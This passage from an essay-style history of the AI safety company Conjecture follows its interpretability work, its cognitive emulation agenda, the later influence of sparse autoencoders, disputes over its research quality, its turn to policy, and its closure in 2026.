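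Omega answered that the large labs' conduct didn't remove their concerns about Conjecture, though they agreed that Conjecture contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic. The executives' example also supports the other side of the argument, because Anthropic made its prediction in a pitch to investors. Ambition may explain why the labs wanted superintelligence, but they still needed investors who believed that AI would be profitable.

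## What happened to the research between 2022 and 2026

The founders' third claim was that product work would not compete with alignment research. In November 2022, before the company sold anything, Leahy and colleagues reviewed its first eight months and concluded that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress" on alignment. They had found no new method for making networks easier to interpret, and their attempts to coordinate with other organisations had not slowed capabilities relative to safety.

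### The first eight months

The interpretability team worked on polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. This makes it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time, so the team proposed a different unit, the polytope. In many networks, a neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that rises in a straight line with its input. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A polytope is the flat-sided region of inputs that share a pattern.

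The team found less polysemanticity in polytopes than in neurons. But ten neurons can produce up to 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, and a large model has millions of neurons, so nobody could examine its polytopes one by one. Leahy and colleagues wrote that the framework had no clear implications for interpreting networks better, and called its current practical value negligible. They also thought the team had spent too long polishing it.

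"Simulators" was an essay by janus, a pseudonym shared by two of the company's researchers. It developed the launch post's view of language models as simulators of many characters, in which a character may want something but it makes little sense to ask what the model wants. The essay took months to produce and was popular, but Leahy and colleagues reported that experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions about such models, did not find it helpful. Leahy and colleagues had more hope for a later post in the series, on why models give such uniform answers after reinforcement learning based on human ratings. That post needed a correction because OpenAI had trained the model it discussed by another method.

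The incubator, Refine, took five people. Most of them said its main benefit was immersion in the field and a better grasp of what makes alignment hard. Shimi had wanted the programme to produce radically different research agendas, but it didn't. Conjecture cancelled any further rounds for the foreseeable future. It had more success supporting other people's training programmes, and provided a legal and financial home for ARENA and for the London cohort of SERI MATS.

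In 2022, slow fundraising from alignment donors, rather than product work, took senior staff away from research. Leahy and colleagues admitted that they had overestimated how much it would help to make their work legible to donors, and that they had polished it partly for fear of embarrassing themselves. The founders' case for venture capital had not mentioned that raising money from donors also took time away from research.

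The company then switched to short research cycles and promised to publish rougher work. It said the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly favoured publishing small results. Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, was less sure about the pace. He pointed out that people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have spent a long time thinking about the problem, and asked how Conjecture chose what to work on in a two-week sprint. Nobody from the company replied to him in the comments on the post.

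Leahy and colleagues said that Lemma Labs, the new product arm, would use the company's infrastructure without taking resources from research. Ben Pace doubted this, though the team had otherwise pleasantly surprised him; he had given 87% odds that it would be less competent on alignment than it turned out to be. He thought it plausible that a product would need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable, and that the organisation would stop focusing on alignment during that time. If he was right about the timing, the company would run out of money long before its products could pay for any research.

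### Cognitive emulation

In early 2023 Leahy and Alfour proposed a single agenda, cognitive emulation (CoEm), which aimed to build AI that reasons in bounded, human-like steps. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an introduction for newcomers, such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

The builder of a CoEm breaks a task into small steps and gives each to ordinary code or to a neural network whose behaviour people can understand. For a tax question, one component might find the relevant rule, another might take the figures from the customer's papers, and ordinary code would do the sum. The system must keep an accurate record of how it reached the answer. A builder can make the system more bounded by moving more work into steps people can check, or by using a smaller model for the rest.

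This might appeal to customers as well as to safety researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes 50 steps and each one goes right 99% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 0.99^50 = 61% of the time. If people or programs check every step and fix nine errors out of ten, each step goes right 99.9% of the time and the whole task succeeds 95% of the time.

Leahy acknowledged that a bounded system would not protect users from their own harmful requests, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a second-hand digest of his interviews and essays. Someone could also make the system dangerous by removing its limits or running it in an open-ended loop. CoEm was meant to let people control a system, which Leahy considered easier than alignment in his stronger sense. Conjecture also expected a CoEm to be worse than the best chatbots at some creative tasks.

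Conjecture withheld much of the technical plan under its infohazard policy. Readers asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the proposal, but had received no answer by June 2023. Omega, a group of anonymous critics, thought the project was extremely ambitious and suggested that Conjecture show the details to a few trusted outsiders if the details were too dangerous to publish.

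One of those assumptions became clearer in 2024, when a former intern published an account of the company's strategy, with comments from staff. The "alignment tax" is the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. Most safety researchers try to keep it low because AI companies will not adopt a method with a high tax, but Conjecture did not try to do this. One reader objected that some developers would go on building opaque models, and that he couldn't see how a CoEm would match them. The former intern replied that the agenda was based on the assumption that governments would stop anyone from building an unsafe competitor.

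That is a coherent answer for a research programme, but it doesn't help a business. Conjecture had to sell a weaker and safer system to customers who could already rent the opaque models, and no government was about to stop them. Such a system might be worth having if regulation restricted the opaque models.

### Who left, and who worked on products

The two people behind janus left in late 2022, before Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation. Many of the interpretability researchers left after that change, including Lee Sharkey, who had contributed to the polytope work. The timing suggests that they left over the new research agenda rather than products.

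Omega estimated in June 2023 that about a third of the staff worked on products, which would be seven people out of 22. Marius Hobbhahn understood from current and former staff that only about eight people had been involved in the public research, not all of them full-time. If both figures are roughly right, nearly as many people worked on products as on the published research. At the $250,000 a person assumed earlier, seven people cost $1.75 million a year. Verbalize, the transcription product, would have needed about 14,600 subscribers at $10 a month to cover that. There is no sign that products were paying for research by then.

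### The argument over quality

Conjecture published a lot. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists 59 posts by or about the company. Omega thought most of the research was poor, and that all of it together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, the least demanding kind of publication in machine learning. They found this disappointing from a company with about $10 million and 20 people. They complained that the posts left assumptions unstated, did not say how confident the writers were, and used cherry-picked evidence. For example, "Simulators" ended by speculating, without a rigorous argument, that a model playing a superintelligent character would itself be superintelligent. Omega preferred Redwood's work, which drew on a similar pool of mostly inexperienced researchers.

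Omega and Conjecture agreed that the output had been weak but disagreed about why. Leahy and colleagues thought they had polished their work too much, while Omega found many of the posts hard to understand. Omega also thought the company had hired too quickly. They argued that a research company should stay small until it has an agenda that other researchers find exciting, just as a start-up normally stays small until it has a product that people want. They advised Conjecture to freeze junior hiring and get more help from experienced mentors.

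Hobbhahn defended Conjecture. He said it was placing bets on rare successes, so that outsiders should judge how it chose and dropped projects rather than what it had found so far. The posts were labelled as preliminary, and he thought it healthy for the field to share unfinished work. He added that "Simulators" had made a huge difference to many people. Several independent researchers he knew had changed direction because of two other posts, one on sparse coding and one by Beren and Sid Black on the singular value decomposition. (This technique splits each of a model's tables of weights into separate directions, many of which turned out to correspond to recognisable groups of words.)

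A simple calculation supports part of his case. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of a major success with a good team and a 1% chance with a bad one. After 20 projects, the good team will have no major success 36% of the time and the bad team 82% of the time. Twenty failures in a row are therefore evidence that a team is bad, but a bad team is only a little more than twice as likely to produce them as a good one.

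Rohin Shah replied that this doesn't tell a donor whom to fund, since anybody can say they are betting on rare successes. Conjecture's defenders had to give reasons for expecting one from this team. Omega made a similar point about the Alignment Research Center, whose theory group had also produced few results. It had three people, and its founder, Paul Christiano, had well-known achievements. Omega asked Hobbhahn how much money and time a team should get before people could expect results, but he didn't give a figure.

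Omega accepted that the posts' influence on independent researchers counted in Conjecture's favour. The sparse-coding post turned out to matter much more than either side could have known in June 2023.

### What became of sparse autoencoders

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren published that post in December 2022 as an interim report. It addressed the same problem as the polytope work. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own combination of neurons, but each neuron then takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate those concepts. It converts the first network's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the original activity from the list. If it works, each number stands for one concept. The three tested it mainly on artificial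 data, for which they knew the right answer.

In September 2023 Sharkey and several independent researchers, led by Hoagy Cunningham, reported that sparse autoencoders found understandable concepts in small language models. Anthropic published similar results a month later. By May 2024 it had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also trained large sparse autoencoders.

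Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders later cooled. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the technique did worse than much simpler methods at recognising harmful requests, and gave research on it a lower priority.

Hobbhahn was right that Conjecture's quick, rough projects could influence the field. He was well placed to know, since he had just announced a new safety organisation, Apollo Research, with Sharkey among its founders. It is harder to say how much credit Conjecture deserves, because Anthropic had suggested a similar approach in September 2022 and other people would probably have developed it within a year or so anyway. Conjecture didn't benefit much, because it moved to cognitive emulation within about three months of the post and Sharkey continued the work elsewhere. Leahy could reply that he wanted a solution to alignment rather than a popular method,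 and the DeepMind results partly support him.

### From research to policy

In *Conjecture: 2 Years* (February 2024), Leahy wrote that the company had grown from seven people to 20. It had at least 22 in mid-2023, so it had stopped growing. He also wrote that it had advised politicians and built state-of-the-art language models. He probably meant models that were good for their size, since a frontier model would have cost far more than the company is known to have raised.

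This last activity had been growing for some time. The founders were dismissive of coordination at first but had changed their minds by November 2022. In 2023 Leahy told the House of Lords that AI developers should be liable for the damage their systems cause, and that the government should cap the computing power used in a training run and have a tested way to halt powerful systems. That November he attended the British government's AI Safety Summit. He also worked to promote a pause with the campaign group ControlAI, which was run by Andrea Miotti, who had come from Conjecture. In 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Chris Scammell and Shimi published *The Compendium*, a long case against the race to AGI.

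The former intern's account explains the reasoning behind this. Conjecture's leaders thought the big AI companies had persuaded nearly everyone, including most safety researchers, to treat ever larger opaque models as the natural course of events. They wanted to present a different future forcefully enough that people would have to debate it. They were even wary of groups that test models for dangerous abilities, because the tests might make the existing path look safe enough.

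A commenter on that account thought cooperation with the AI companies would be safer. He argued that Conjecture's pessimism was a minority view, probably even among safety researchers, and that a minority should not take actions that most reasonable people think could go very badly. He said a group affiliated with the company had already run advertisements against safety efforts it considered too timid. Omega had complained earlier, citing confidential sources, that Conjecture exaggerated its standing in the field to governments and that its outreach was losing goodwill among policymakers. The company's executives objected in general to vaguely described private conversations. They also suspected that the worry about unilateral action really came from their criticism of effective altruists for supporting the large AI labs.

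The technical work continued under the name "cognitive software". In a roadmap for 2025 and beyond, Conjecture argued that developers should build AI systems the way engineers build other software, from written specifications and separate, testable modules. It considered formal guarantees of how a system would behave a speculative, long-term possibility.

### The end of the company

In 2025 Conjecture pivoted to a product. In March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective* that the company was coming to an end and that he was becoming US Director of ControlAI, which he had already been advising.

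*Lessons from Connor Leahy* cites the retrospective for the company's reasons. Funding constraints and commercial competition helped push the company towards its 2025 pivot, and the company ended after making it. Leahy had also changed his mind about how to reduce the risk from AI. He had come to think that technical progress was not enough by itself, that society had built new technology much faster than institutions able to manage it, and that people could still change the outcome through civic action and their governments.

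Money and competition could have ended the company even if Leahy had still fully believed in cognitive emulation. His change of view better explains why he joined a campaign group instead of starting another laboratory. He had already been lobbying for limits on AI for three years while running Conjecture, so the change was not sudden. A founder whose company has closed has an obvious reason to emphasise what he learned rather than its commercial failure, but Leahy's lobbying began before the closure.

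The third claim did not hold after the pivot. In 2022, Leahy had expected easy products to pay for more and more research. The company could do both research and products while investors' money paid for both, but when money was short, it needed a product that sold. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* treats the pivot as a case of commercial pressure redirecting a safety agenda.

At ControlAI he has called for an international ban on superintelligence. He argues that governments could monitor compliance because advanced AI depends on large, visible data centres and on chips from a few suppliers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first American bill proposing such a ban, but it has not become law.
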